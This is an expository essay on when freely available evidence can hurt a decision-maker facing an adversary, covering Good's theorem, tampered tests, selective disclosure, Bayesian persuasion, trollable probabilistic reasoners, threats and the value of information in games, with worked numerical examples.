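# When acting on evidence that an adversary can shape makes a decision-maker exploitable, and whether discarding information helps

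## Why is free information normally harmless, and what does an adversary change?

Decision theory studies how to choose under uncertainty. One of its central results is that a person who can make a relevant observation for free before choosing never expects to do worse by making it. This result has been proved, so when free evidence does hurt, some premise of the proof has failed. Often the cause is an adversary, meaning another party who gains from the decision-maker's errors or concessions and can influence what she observes. Examples are a seller who picks which customer reviews a buyer will read and a spammer who rewords messages until a filter lets them through. A buyer who ignored reviews could not be misled by the seller's selection, but she would also learn nothing from honest reviews.

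In a simple example, a sealed box holds either a red ball or a blue one. The ball's colour is the state of the world, the fact that the decision-maker does not know. Her prior, the probabilities she assigns before seeing any evidence, gives each colour one half. She guesses a colour and earns 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Before guessing, she may see the result of a test that matches the ball 80% of the time, whichever colour it is. The result is her observation, and the 80% figure describes the reporting protocol, the rule that generates observations in each state.

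A red result occurs either when the ball is red and the test is correct, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or when the ball is blue and the test is wrong, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability that the ball is red given a red result is therefore 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Replacing the prior with this new probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, is called conditioning.

A policy assigns an action to each possible observation. The guesser has four policies: always guess red, always guess blue, follow the test, or reverse it. Their expected payoffs (averages weighted by probability) are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. Access to the test raises her best expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.8, and this gain of 0.3 is the value of information.

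### Good's theorem

The general result is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each follows correctly from the evidence it uses. Good answered that the better-informed choice has at least as high an expected payoff. Frank Ramsey had already reached this result in an unpublished note of the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson had made a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage had also reached the result in 1954.

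The proof is short. Write f(a, k) for what action a contributes to the expected payoff through the cases in which observation k occurs. It is the sum, over all states s, of P(s and k) × u(a, s), where u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one action for all the cases, and expects

maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k).

Someone who looks first conditions on k and takes the action with the highest expected payoff given k. Conditioning divides every f(a, k) by the same number, P(k), so this is also the action with the highest f(a, k). She expects

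Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k).

Let a* be the best uninformed action. For each observation k, the largest f(a, k) is at least f(a*, k). Summing over k gives the theorem that the expected maximum is at least the maximum expectation. The two are equal only if one action is best after every observation. In the example, f is 0.4 for guessing the colour shown and 0.1 for guessing the other, so a guesser who looks expects to earn 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while one who doesn't look expects 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

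Savage gave an even shorter argument. Choosing without looking amounts to adopting a constant policy, and that policy is still available after looking, since "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* turns this into the principle that a rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to any question, if she can do so freely. The ways of depending on the answer include what they call vacuous dependence, which is doing the same act whatever the answer, so allowing dependence only adds options and cannot make the best one worse.

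None of this requires an honest source. In an example of Ahmed and Salow's, a bettor who can stake $1 at even money on a horse may first hear a tip. She thinks the horse wins with probability x if the tipster forecasts a win and y if he forecasts a loss, and she bets only if the probability given his forecast exceeds one half. x need not be larger than y, so a tipster she knows always lies is as useful to her as one she knows never lies. She needs only some opinion about his reliability. By her own probabilities, listening is then guaranteed to do at least as well in expectation as not listening, though the tip may still mislead her.

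Some sources of information are better than others for every purpose. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman that calls one experiment more informative than another if any level of risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. By Blackwell's theorem, as stated by Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, one source is at least as good as another in every one-person decision problem exactly when the other is a garbling of it, meaning that someone with the better source's signals could imitate the worse source by scrambling them at random. For example, an 80% test is better than a 70% test because reversing one result in six at random turns the former into the latter. Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons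 of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two states, the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, are enough to describe the ordering. Deliberately degrading the evidence can therefore never help a lone decision-maker who handles signals correctly.

### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives several conditions for free information to be harmless. Looking must not change the state being observed, as it does in a film where Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The decision-maker must also be certain that she will condition on the result and then take the best action. A prisoner who expects a mindworm to make her update on the opposite of whatever she sees has good reason not to look. A "compulsive loser", who updates correctly but then picks the worst act available, also has good reason not to look.

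The decision-maker must also rank her options by expected utility. Many people do not. In the Allais paradox, they choose between gambles in a way that gives certainty extra weight, which no expected-utility calculation can reproduce. Ahmed and Salow describe how such a person may pay a bookie $1 to let her choose before she learns something relevant. They take no side in the dispute over whether that makes her irrational.

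The proof also assumes that she knows the reporting protocol, that the protocol does not respond to her policy, and that nobody else acts differently because she is informed. These conditions are obvious when the evidence comes from a thermometer, but they become central once somebody else has a stake in her decision. They enter the proof through P(s and k) and u(a, s), which stay the same whether or not she looks and whatever she plans to do with the result.

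Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a case in which free information halves a chooser's expected winnings. A reliable predictor fills two boxes according to whether she expects the chooser to look out of the window and check for rain. The weather itself doesn't affect the money. If the predictor expects a look, she puts $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one; if not, she puts $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The chooser starts out 50% confident that the predictor expected a look. If the chooser doesn't look, she takes the white box, worth $1 on average. If she does, she becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which is worth 50 cents by her earlier probabilities. Schwarz uses causal decision theory here, which treats the contents of the boxes as fixed while the chooser deliberates.

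### A tampered test

Now an adversary who knows the colour of the ball intercepts the test. In a share t of cases he replaces the result with the wrong colour, and the remaining results are still right 80% of the time. A guesser who trusts the reports therefore earns 0.8(1 − t), the probability that a report matches the ball, while ignoring them earns 0.5. The two are equal at t = 3/8, and above that a guesser who trusts the reports would be better off without the test.

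If she knows t, however, she can do better than ignore a test that is mostly wrong.

| Share of results replaced (t) | Trusting | Ignoring | Reversing | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

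An adversary who faces a guesser of this kind stops tampering at t = 3/8. At that point the test is worthless to her but does her no harm, and any further tampering would make it informative again. Past t = 3/4, the reversed reports are more accurate than the untouched test. If he falsifies every result, she can recover the true colour by reversing each report, because he had to know the colour to get it wrong every time.

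The thesis *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) uses the standard graph of a detector's correct-alarm rate against its false-alarm rate. On the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, the detector is "blind" and no more informative than a coin toss. Below the diagonal, where the false-alarm rate is higher, flipping the detector's decisions is enough to make it useful again.

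In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013), Kailkhura, Han and colleagues analysed how an attacker can corrupt the yes/no reports that many sensors send to a fusion centre. The centre knows what share of the sensors he controls but not which ones. It is blind, in their definition, when it can do no better than decide on its prior alone. The attacker needs half the sensors to blind it, because they can only flip their own readings, and some flips turn a wrong reading into a right one. If each sensor is 80% accurate, flipping a share α of the reports leaves accuracy at 0.8 − 0.6α, which reaches one half at α = 1/2. With sensors that always reported the opposite of the truth, he would need only three eighths. Against a centre that knows his strategy and responds optimally, an attacker with fewer than half the sensors should flip every reading, but one with more than half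 should flip only some. If he controls 80% of the sensors, flipping each reading with probability 0.625 makes the data worthless, whereas flipping them all would let the centre treat the reports as evidence for the opposite.

Every row of the table is consistent with Good's theorem, since the best available payoff for a guesser who knows t never drops below 0.5. To do worse, she has to be wrong about t. If she believes it is 0.1 when it is really 0.6, she trusts the reports, expects 0.72 and gets 0.32. If she believes it is 0.6 when nobody has touched the test, she reverses good results and gets 0.2. In both cases she was right to use the evidence by her own probabilities, but she would have earned 0.5 by ignoring it. If she is merely uncertain about t and has a probability for each possible value, only the average matters for a single report, and the theorem still applies. Using the evidence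 can hurt her when that average is wrong, and an adversary who knows what she believes can make it wrong.

### What counts as exploitation, and where the harm comes from

A decision-maker is exploitable if some strategy available to an adversary gives her a lower expected payoff than a stated baseline, calculated using the adversary's actual strategy rather than her beliefs about it. The usual baseline is what she would get by ignoring the observation, which here is 0.5. A guesser who always trusts the test is exploitable if the adversary can raise t above 3/8. A guesser who always reverses the test falls below the baseline even if the adversary does nothing, so she is exploitable too.

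Whether the guesser counts as exploited depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the 0.8 payoff from an honest test, any tampering counts as exploitation, and even a guesser who knows t and responds perfectly loses 0.3 when t is 3/8. Discarding the reports would not recover any of that loss, so the payoff from ignoring them is the better baseline for deciding whether to discard them.

People fall below that baseline for different reasons. The guesser with the wrong value of t has misread the protocol, and a better model of the adversary would help her at least as much as ignoring the test. Someone else may have no basis for assigning any probability to tampering, in which case Good's proof doesn't apply, because it averages over such probabilities. Wheeler shows that a person who works with a range of probabilities and guards against the worst of them can strictly prefer not to see the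 result of a fair coin toss.

Responsiveness can hurt the decision-maker even when she has the protocol right. Schwarz's predictor pays less to a chooser who looks. In a game, an opponent who knows that a player is informed may change his move in a way that hurts her. But Lehrer and Rosenberg note that extra information cannot lower her equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The tampered test is a zero-sum game if the adversary wants only to make her guess wrong.

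Information can harm someone who processes it incorrectly, even without an adversary. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, models agents who take signals at face value. In one of his examples, the states a, b and c have probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and a bet wins 1 in state b and loses 1 in the other two. In state a the agent learns only that the state is a or b, in state b she learns that it is b, and in state c she learns only that it is b or c. Each signal makes her think b is more likely than not, so she always bets and loses 1/7 on average. Without the signals she would have declined the bet. If she had considered when the signal "a or b" is sent, she would have seen that it comes only in state a. Her mistake is close to misreading the protocol that generates the signals.

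Geanakoplos also proves which three conditions an agent's reasoning must meet for extra information to be safe for her. She must never rule out the true state. Whatever she knows, she must also know in every other state she considers possible. And the sets of states that different signals leave open must never partly overlap, as {a, b} and {b, c} do. If any of these conditions fails, she would do better with a coarser signal in some decision problem.

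Ahmed and Salow argue that a perfectly careful observer can be in the same position. Someone who glances at a clock hand on an unmarked face may be able to place it only to within one step either way, without knowing which three positions her glance has left open. If the hand points to an odd number, two of those three are even, so she will bet on even and lose. Critics reply that a person can always tell what her evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer that this is far from obvious. That seems fair, and it is enough to keep Good's theorem from being a platitude.

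The main remedies all use less of the information in an observation. Ignoring means choosing the same action, or the same mix of actions, whatever one observes. Coarsening means conditioning only on a broader event that contains the observation, as when the guesser reads the colour on a laboratory report but skips a comment field that the adversary can edit. Underweighting means letting the observation move beliefs or actions less than it would at full value, for instance by treating the 80% test as a 65% test. The guesser would still name the colour shown, but underweighting matters when she also decides how much to stake.

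Savage's remark does not address the need for commitment, which means fixing a policy in advance so that one cannot revise it when revision would look better. A person who is free to ignore an observation is also free to use it, and if she conditions on it and then maximises, she will use it whenever she believes it is informative. If the chooser in Schwarz's example could bind herself beforehand to take the white box, she could look out of the window and still expect her dollar.

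## How can true evidence mislead someone who updates on it?

The adversary in the tampered-test example had to falsify results, but he can do similar damage by choosing which true results the decision-maker sees. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not hold a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If he mentions only the favourable signs, a listener who updates on each remark will grow steadily more confident that the box holds a diamond, whether or not it does. Economists call this practice selective disclosure.

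### Three passes out of ten

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one is worth nothing. A good product passes a test with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, independently each time. The seller runs the test ten times. His label has room for three results. If the product passes at least three times, he prints three passes. Otherwise, he leaves the label blank.

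Each pass multiplies the odds that the product is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A naive buyer reads the label as if the seller had run only three tests, and so moves from even odds to 1.5³ = 3.375 to 1, a probability of 0.77.

A buyer who knows the seller's reporting protocol works out how often such a label would appear for a good product and for a bad one. Ten tests give at least three passes with probability 0.988 if the product is good and 0.833 if it is bad. Her probability that the product is good is therefore 0.988/(0.988 + 0.833), or about 0.54. A blank label would lower it to 0.07.

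A third buyer ignores the label and keeps her probability at 0.5. Each of the three buys if her probability exceeds the price. Their expected payoffs before anyone sees the label are as follows.

| Price | Naive | Knows the protocol | Ignores the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.221 | 0.200 |

At a price of 0.70, ignoring the label would save the naive buyer 0.143. At 0.52 it would cost her 0.021, because the label, though weak evidence, is strong enough to justify buying at that price. She would need about seven purchases at 0.52 to earn back what she loses on one at 0.70, and a seller who knows she is naive has no reason to offer her the lower price. At 0.30 everyone buys after seeing three passes, and the informed buyer does better only because she alone understands what a blank label means.

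As Good's theorem guarantees, the informed buyer never does worse than the one who ignores the label. But the seller's selection still leaves her worse off than if she could see all ten results, which would be worth 0.038 to her at a price of 0.70 and 0.109 at 0.52.

How much the buyer should discount the label depends on how many tests the seller ran. Three passes justify 0.77 if he ran only three tests, 0.68 if he ran five, 0.54 if he ran ten, and barely more than 0.50 if he ran twenty. A buyer who thinks the seller ran five tests when he ran ten will overpay at any price between 0.54 and 0.68, even though she allows for selection.

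The limited space on the label also matters. If it had room for all ten results and the buyer knew the seller had run ten tests, she could count every missing result as a fail. Three passes would then lower her probability to about 0.16. A seller with four passes would show all four so that she did not mistake him for a seller with three. The same reasoning applies at every number, so each seller would show all his passes. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981.

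Unravelling fails when the buyer does not know how much evidence exists. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies this problem for large datasets. A seller with a lot of data and a poor product can drop unfavourable observations until what remains looks like the complete dataset of a seller with less data and a better product. The buyer cannot tell the two apart, so her estimate of quality falls somewhere in between. Compared with full information, the seller who trimmed his data gains, while the seller with little data and a good product meets with scepticism even though he discloses everything.

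### When is face value the right value?

The label would look the same if a neutral laboratory had drawn three of the ten results at random and all three were passes, and 0.77 would then be correct. Statisticians call the condition that separates the two cases coarsening at random, and Grünwald and Halpern (2002) discuss it in *Updating Probabilities*. Conditioning on a report's content gives the right answer only if the report was equally likely in every state compatible with it.

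Suppose the label names tests 2, 5 and 9. The laboratory picks those three with probability 1/120, whatever happened in the other seven. A seller who chooses at random among his passes also picks them with probability 1/120 if all ten tests were passes, but he is certain to pick them if the other seven were fails. The seller is therefore more likely to name these three when the other tests went badly, and a buyer who considers only the three results on the label misses this.

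Grünwald and Halpern illustrate the mistake with a puzzle about three prisoners, which has the same structure as the Monty Hall problem. Two of the three will be executed. One prisoner asks the jailer to name another who will die. If he conditions only on the fact that the named man will die, his estimate of his own chance of execution drops from 2/3 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. That can't be right, because if every possible answer would lower his estimate to 1/2, it should have been 1/2 before he asked. If the jailer picks at random when he could name either of the other two, the prisoner's chance of execution stays at 2/3.

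The remedy is to condition on the fact that the source gave this report, which requires a list of every report it might have given and the probability of each in each state. Grünwald and Halpern point out that people often lack such a list, and may realise they need one only after the report arrives.

### How wrong can a naive observer become?

*Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies how much damage an adversary can do just by hiding information. In the model, an observer tries to predict some future yes/no variables that depend on a set of present ones. The adversary sees all the present values and can hide up to a fixed number of them, but cannot alter any. The observer applies Bayes' rule correctly to the values she sees, but she treats a hidden value as merely unknown and never asks why it is missing.

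The main result is that the observer's prediction can be as wrong as possible. To see how, suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each faulty with probability 0.0069, and fails if even one part is faulty. About seven parts will be faulty on average, so an observer with no inspection reports gives failure a probability of 99.9%. Now suppose seven parts are in fact faulty and the adversary hides the reports on those seven. The observer sees 993 sound parts and seven blanks. She gives each blank the usual 0.0069 chance of being a fault, concludes that all seven are probably fine, and puts the chance of failure at about 5%. The machine is certain to fail, so she would have been almost exactly right if she had ignored the reports.

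Estornell and colleagues prove that as the number of variables grows, the average distance between the observer's prediction and the correct one can approach its maximum, under any reasonable measure of distance between probability distributions. They assume the adversary can hide as many values as he likes, but note that being able to hide any constant fraction of them is enough.

They also show that the best values to hide can be very hard to find. In general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any polynomial factor of the best one, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (the P = NP question). This gives the observer only limited protection, because it concerns the worst case. In the machine example, it is obvious what to hide. If each present value adds a fixed amount to the probability of a future one, the adversary can quickly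 find the best choice by ranking the values and hiding those at the top. In their experiments on randomly generated networks, a simple method was highly effective: hide one value at a time, always choosing the most damaging.

Estornell and colleagues assume an observer who handles probabilities perfectly and never suspects manipulation. They defend this assumption by saying that such systems are common, and cite trading algorithms that learned from the list of outstanding orders and proved vulnerable to traders who placed fake ones. That example involves false signals rather than hidden ones, but it does support the claim that designers overlook adversaries.

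### How far do people allow for selection?

People fall between the naive buyer and the informed one. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students that closely resembles the seller example. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender could show a few of the drawn balls to a receiver, who then stated a probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this probability was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Everyone knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

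When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, the correct answer was 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82, which was also the receivers' average guess. When the sender had fifty balls and showed one A, the average guess fell to 0.64. If every sender with fifty balls had shown his best one, the correct answer would have been barely above 0.50, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in fifty draws more than 99% of the time.

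Some of that optimism was justified. A minority of senders held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked deceiving people. Farina and colleagues therefore also calculated the best guesses given what senders actually did. Receivers understood that they were seeing selected evidence, but by this measure they did not discount it enough. For messages that looked equally favourable, going from one available ball to fifty should have lowered guesses by 26 percentage points, but lowered them by 17. When senders could show three balls, going from three available to ten should have lowered guesses by 31 points, but lowered them by 25.

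Selection sometimes made the evidence more informative. Farina and colleagues measured how much an ideal receiver could have learned from the senders' actual choices, as the correlation between her guess and the urn's true colour. With three balls shown, this was 0.73 when the sender had only three, 0.82 when he had ten and 0.39 when he had fifty. A sender who cannot find three good balls among ten reveals a lot about the urn. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, likewise find that selection can make a sample more informative to an evaluator who anticipates it, for instance when the noise in the data is normally distributed. A receiver who discarded every selected sample would have lost the most informative messages in the experiment.

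A second adversary with the opposite interest does not always cancel out the first. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example. A fifth of the available observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows 9s, while the other wants a low one and shows 4s. If the receiver sees equal numbers of each and takes the average, she gets 6.5. Every number is real, but her estimate is too high because 9s make up half of what she sees and only a fifth of the available observations.

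Cao and Sun's remedy changes the rules for the advocates and leaves the receiver as naive as before. Each side gets the same number of slots, and each slot is reserved for a particular observation and stays empty if the advocate withholds that observation. The first advocate shows only his 9s, which are a fifth of his observations, so he fills a fifth of his slots, while his opponent shows only 4s and fills four fifths. In a large sample, the visible record is then 20% 9s and 80% 4s, which averages 5. This works because neither side can use the slots for its unfavourable findings to show more favourable ones, a rule that few real debates could enforce.

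### The prosecutor and the judge

Even a receiver who makes no mistakes may gain nothing from a source that is trying to influence her. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She counts both kinds of error equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Her prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the judge knows what he chose. The law requires him to report the outcome in full.

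With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it incriminates 30 + 30 = 60 and clears 40. Half of the 60 are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in that case. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

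The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted. A Bayesian judge's probabilities of guilt after the investigation must average out to her prior of 0.3. If she convicts a share c of defendants, and each conviction needs a probability of at least 0.5, then those convictions contribute at least 0.5c to the average. So 0.5c can be at most 0.3, which means c can be at most 0.6.

The judge decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, because she convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information, but he hasn't made her less accurate than she would be if she ignored him, and he can't as long as she knows the protocol. If she convicted on every incriminating report without asking how he had produced it, he could run an investigation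 that incriminated everybody, and she would be right in only 30 cases.

The baseline protects only the judge, and only by her own standard of a good decision. If she ignores the prosecutor, she acquits 30 guilty people, and if she listens to him, she convicts 30 innocent ones. She considers these outcomes equally bad, but the difference matters to the defendants. If she thought a wrongful conviction was nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she would convict only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9. The prosecutor could then win convictions in at most 0.3/0.9, or 33%, of cases, and she would still do as well as if she had ignored him.

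The model assumes that the prosecutor cannot run extra tests in secret and report only the helpful ones. In this example he would have no reason to, because an incriminating result already secures a conviction and an exonerating one makes the judge certain of innocence. With more than two possible decisions, he may have a reason. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a receiver who chooses action 0 when the probability of the good state is below 1/3, action 2 once it reaches 1/3, and action 3 once it reaches 2/3. The sender always wants the highest action. Once he has persuaded the receiver to choose action 2, he gains by running another test in private and disclosing the result only if it proves the state good.

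A receiver who understands the protocol and expects the sender to disclose results selectively will treat his silence as bad news. Dai and colleagues show that if she is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests he could have run, the sender ends up worse off than if he could have committed to running none. If she knows the maximum number, he can remove her suspicion by running that many useless tests and disclosing all of them.

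### The trolled mathematician

The judge is safe because she can work out how likely each report was. This is much harder for a reasoner who assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and conditions on proofs as they arrive. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski shows that an adversary who presents only valid proofs can push such a reasoner's confidence in an undecided statement as low or as high as he likes.

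Suppose the reasoner gives statement A probability 1/2, and thinks that if A is true, another statement B has an even chance of being true. The adversary, or "troll", shows her a proof that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4. The remaining cases are A true with B true, at 1/4, and A false, at 1/2, so the probability of A falls to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Its odds have halved, from 1:1 to 1:2. If the troll repeats this with a new B that again has probability 1/2 given A, the odds halve again and the probability falls to 1/5. After ten such proofs, it is below one in a thousand.

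Each step looks like sensible reasoning. Demski's real-life example is the Banach–Tarski theorem, by which a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and someone who learns that the axiom has such a strange consequence may reasonably come to doubt it.

The troll needs an endless supply of suitable Bs, and a result from logic gives him one. No algorithm can separate the statements provable in arithmetic from those refutable in it. So if an algorithm produces the reasoner's probabilities, a cutoff of 1/2 given A cannot separate them either. Either some provable statement has a probability of at most 1/2 given A, or some refutable statement has a probability above 1/2, in which case its negation is provable and has a probability below 1/2. In both cases there is a theorem with a probability of at most 1/2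 given A, which the troll can use as B.

Because B is a theorem, "A implies B" and "not-A implies B" are both provable, whether or not A is true. The troll can lower the probability of A with proofs of the first kind, then raise it again with proofs of the second kind, using theorems that are similarly doubtful given not-A. He can keep this up forever if arithmetic neither proves nor refutes A. If arithmetic does settle A, he can make the reasoner almost certain of the wrong answer until the proof or refutation arrives. Demski credits this version of the argument mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It requires only that the reasoner's probabilities be computable, obey elementary logic and never be zero for a theorem.

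The reasoner makes the same mistake as the naive buyer. She conditions on "A implies B" when what she has learned is that somebody chose to show her that proof. Demski reports a colleague's suggestion that someone who expected a troll to show mostly evidence against A would not need to update much on seeing it, but Demski had not found a good way to build this in. A follow-up post, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketches an argument that trolling is fairly easy. The troll does not need proofs that halve the odds, so he needs less computing power. Seven proofs that each cut the odds by a tenth have more effect than one that halves them.

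Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that limits the swings. It gives every sentence of the language a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In the reasoner's model of the reporting protocol, nature draws sentences at random according to these weights, discards any that contradict the earlier ones by elementary logic, and announces the rest one after another. She treats the proofs she sees as these announcements, so when the fifth proof arrives, she conditions on the event that the fifth announcement was the sentence proved.

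This limits the swings in A's probability. As long as the announcements have not settled A, the next one could be A itself, with a probability of at least A's weight, so the probability of A cannot fall below that weight. By the same argument, it cannot rise above 1 minus the weight of not-A. If the weights are 0.02 and 0.03, the probability of A stays between 0.02 and 0.97 until the announcements settle A, whatever order the troll presents his proofs in. The probabilities also converge, and their limits depend on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, but not on the order.

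This answers the original problem, but the guarantee is weak for most statements. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 0.01. The limits allow the probabilities of all the others to swing from below 1% to above 99%, as a reader objected in the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a cartoon version of the result. The choice of sentences to protect is also arbitrary, because one has to choose before knowing which will matter. The prior excludes only contradictions that elementary logic can detect, so it gives some probability to combinations of statements that a longer proof would rule out.

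Another commenter called the way it avoids trolling "a bit cheaty". The reasoner assumes that the proofs are random draws with fixed weights, which is false when a troll is choosing them. The limits still hold, because they depend on what she expects next and not on how the proofs were chosen. But she never learns anything about the troll, and she still expects the next proof to be a random draw however many one-sided proofs he shows her.

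## When does being able to respond leave a player worse off?

The naive buyer and the trolled mathematician lose because they misjudge how their evidence came about. A person who interprets her evidence perfectly can also lose if someone else acts differently because she can respond to it, as happens most clearly in extortion.

### A threat needs a listener

Suppose a man demands 5 from a target and threatens to do her 10 worth of harm if she doesn't pay. Harming her would cost him 2 and gain him nothing. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that such a man has no reason to carry out his threat, before or after she decides. He therefore has to commit himself to it, for instance by staking his reputation, and make sure she knows he has. A target who hears the threat will then pay, because losing 5 is better than losing 10. Paying is her best choice, but he makes the threat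 only because he expects her to pay.

If no message can reach her, a threat cannot change what she does. If he knows this, he leaves her alone, because he would lose 2 by hurting her and gain nothing.

| The target | What he does | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Threatens, and she pays | −5 | 5 |
| Unreachable, and he knows it | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Unreachable, but he thinks she is reachable | Threatens, then does the harm | −10 | −2 |

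Being unreachable leaves her 5 better off if he knows about it and 5 worse off if he doesn't. Suppose he faces many targets, a share q of them unreachable, and cannot tell which. A threat then earns him 5(1 − q) − 2q on average, which is positive as long as q is below 5/7, or about 71%. Below that share, he will keep threatening everybody, and the unreachable targets will fare worst. If he lost 20 instead of 2 by carrying out the harm, he would stop once one target in five was unreachable.

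Schelling's examples are a racketeer, who cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and a kidnapper, who cannot collect a ransom if he has no way to contact the family. He raises the idea of a law, "perhaps impractical", that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. He also considers targets who hear the threat but seem too obstinate or too confused to act on it. He suggests that genuine obstinacy works better than pretending because it is more convincing. But if it fails to convince the threatener and he commits himself anyway, both sides lose, as in the last row of the table.

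The target has to be out of reach, and the man has to know it, before he commits himself. If she leaves town afterward, she gains nothing, because he can no longer back down.

She can cut off only some messages. Schelling describes two governments negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, where one could extract a better deal by threatening to raise some third tariff out of spite. If the other side's negotiators have no authority even to take notice of other goods, they cannot respond to the threat. This is a form of coarsening. The negotiators still respond to offers on cheese and cars, so they keep most of the benefit of talking.

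### When others know that you know

Information can also hurt someone when nobody is threatening her. Take the sealed box again, which is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball. Ann names a colour aloud, and then Bob names one. A player earns 6 if only she or he is right, 2 if both are right, and nothing for a wrong guess.

If neither has seen the ball, Bob should name the colour that Ann did not. He then wins 6 half the time and averages 3, as does Ann. If he copied her, he would win 2 half the time and average 1.

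Now suppose Ann looks into the box first, while Bob watches. She names the true colour, since a wrong guess earns nothing, so Bob copies her and they earn 2 each. The information was free, accurate and relevant, but it reduced Ann's earnings by 1. Bob also earned 1 less, although he learned the colour from her. Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation doesn't help Ann, because Bob knows she won't ignore this one.

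The two outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only his or her own policy. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies how much power such effects give an outsider. This outsider, called a "maven", knows something relevant to the players and decides what to tell them. The paper defines the set of outcomes that he can turn into the only equilibrium of the resulting game, and derives from it a formula for the value of his knowledge. In the guessing game, a maven who had seen the ball could charge Ann up to 1 for not telling her its colour in front of Bob.

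Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual reading of such examples. The figures 3 and 2 come from equilibria of two games that differ both in what Ann knows and in what Bob believes she knows. Neyman argues for placing both situations in a single larger game, where players may be uncertain how well informed the others are. He proves that if only one player's information improves in that game, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

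Ann's average payoff in the four possible cases shows what he means.

| | Bob thinks she has not looked | Bob thinks she has looked |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has not looked | 3 | 1 |
| Ann has looked | 6 | 2 |

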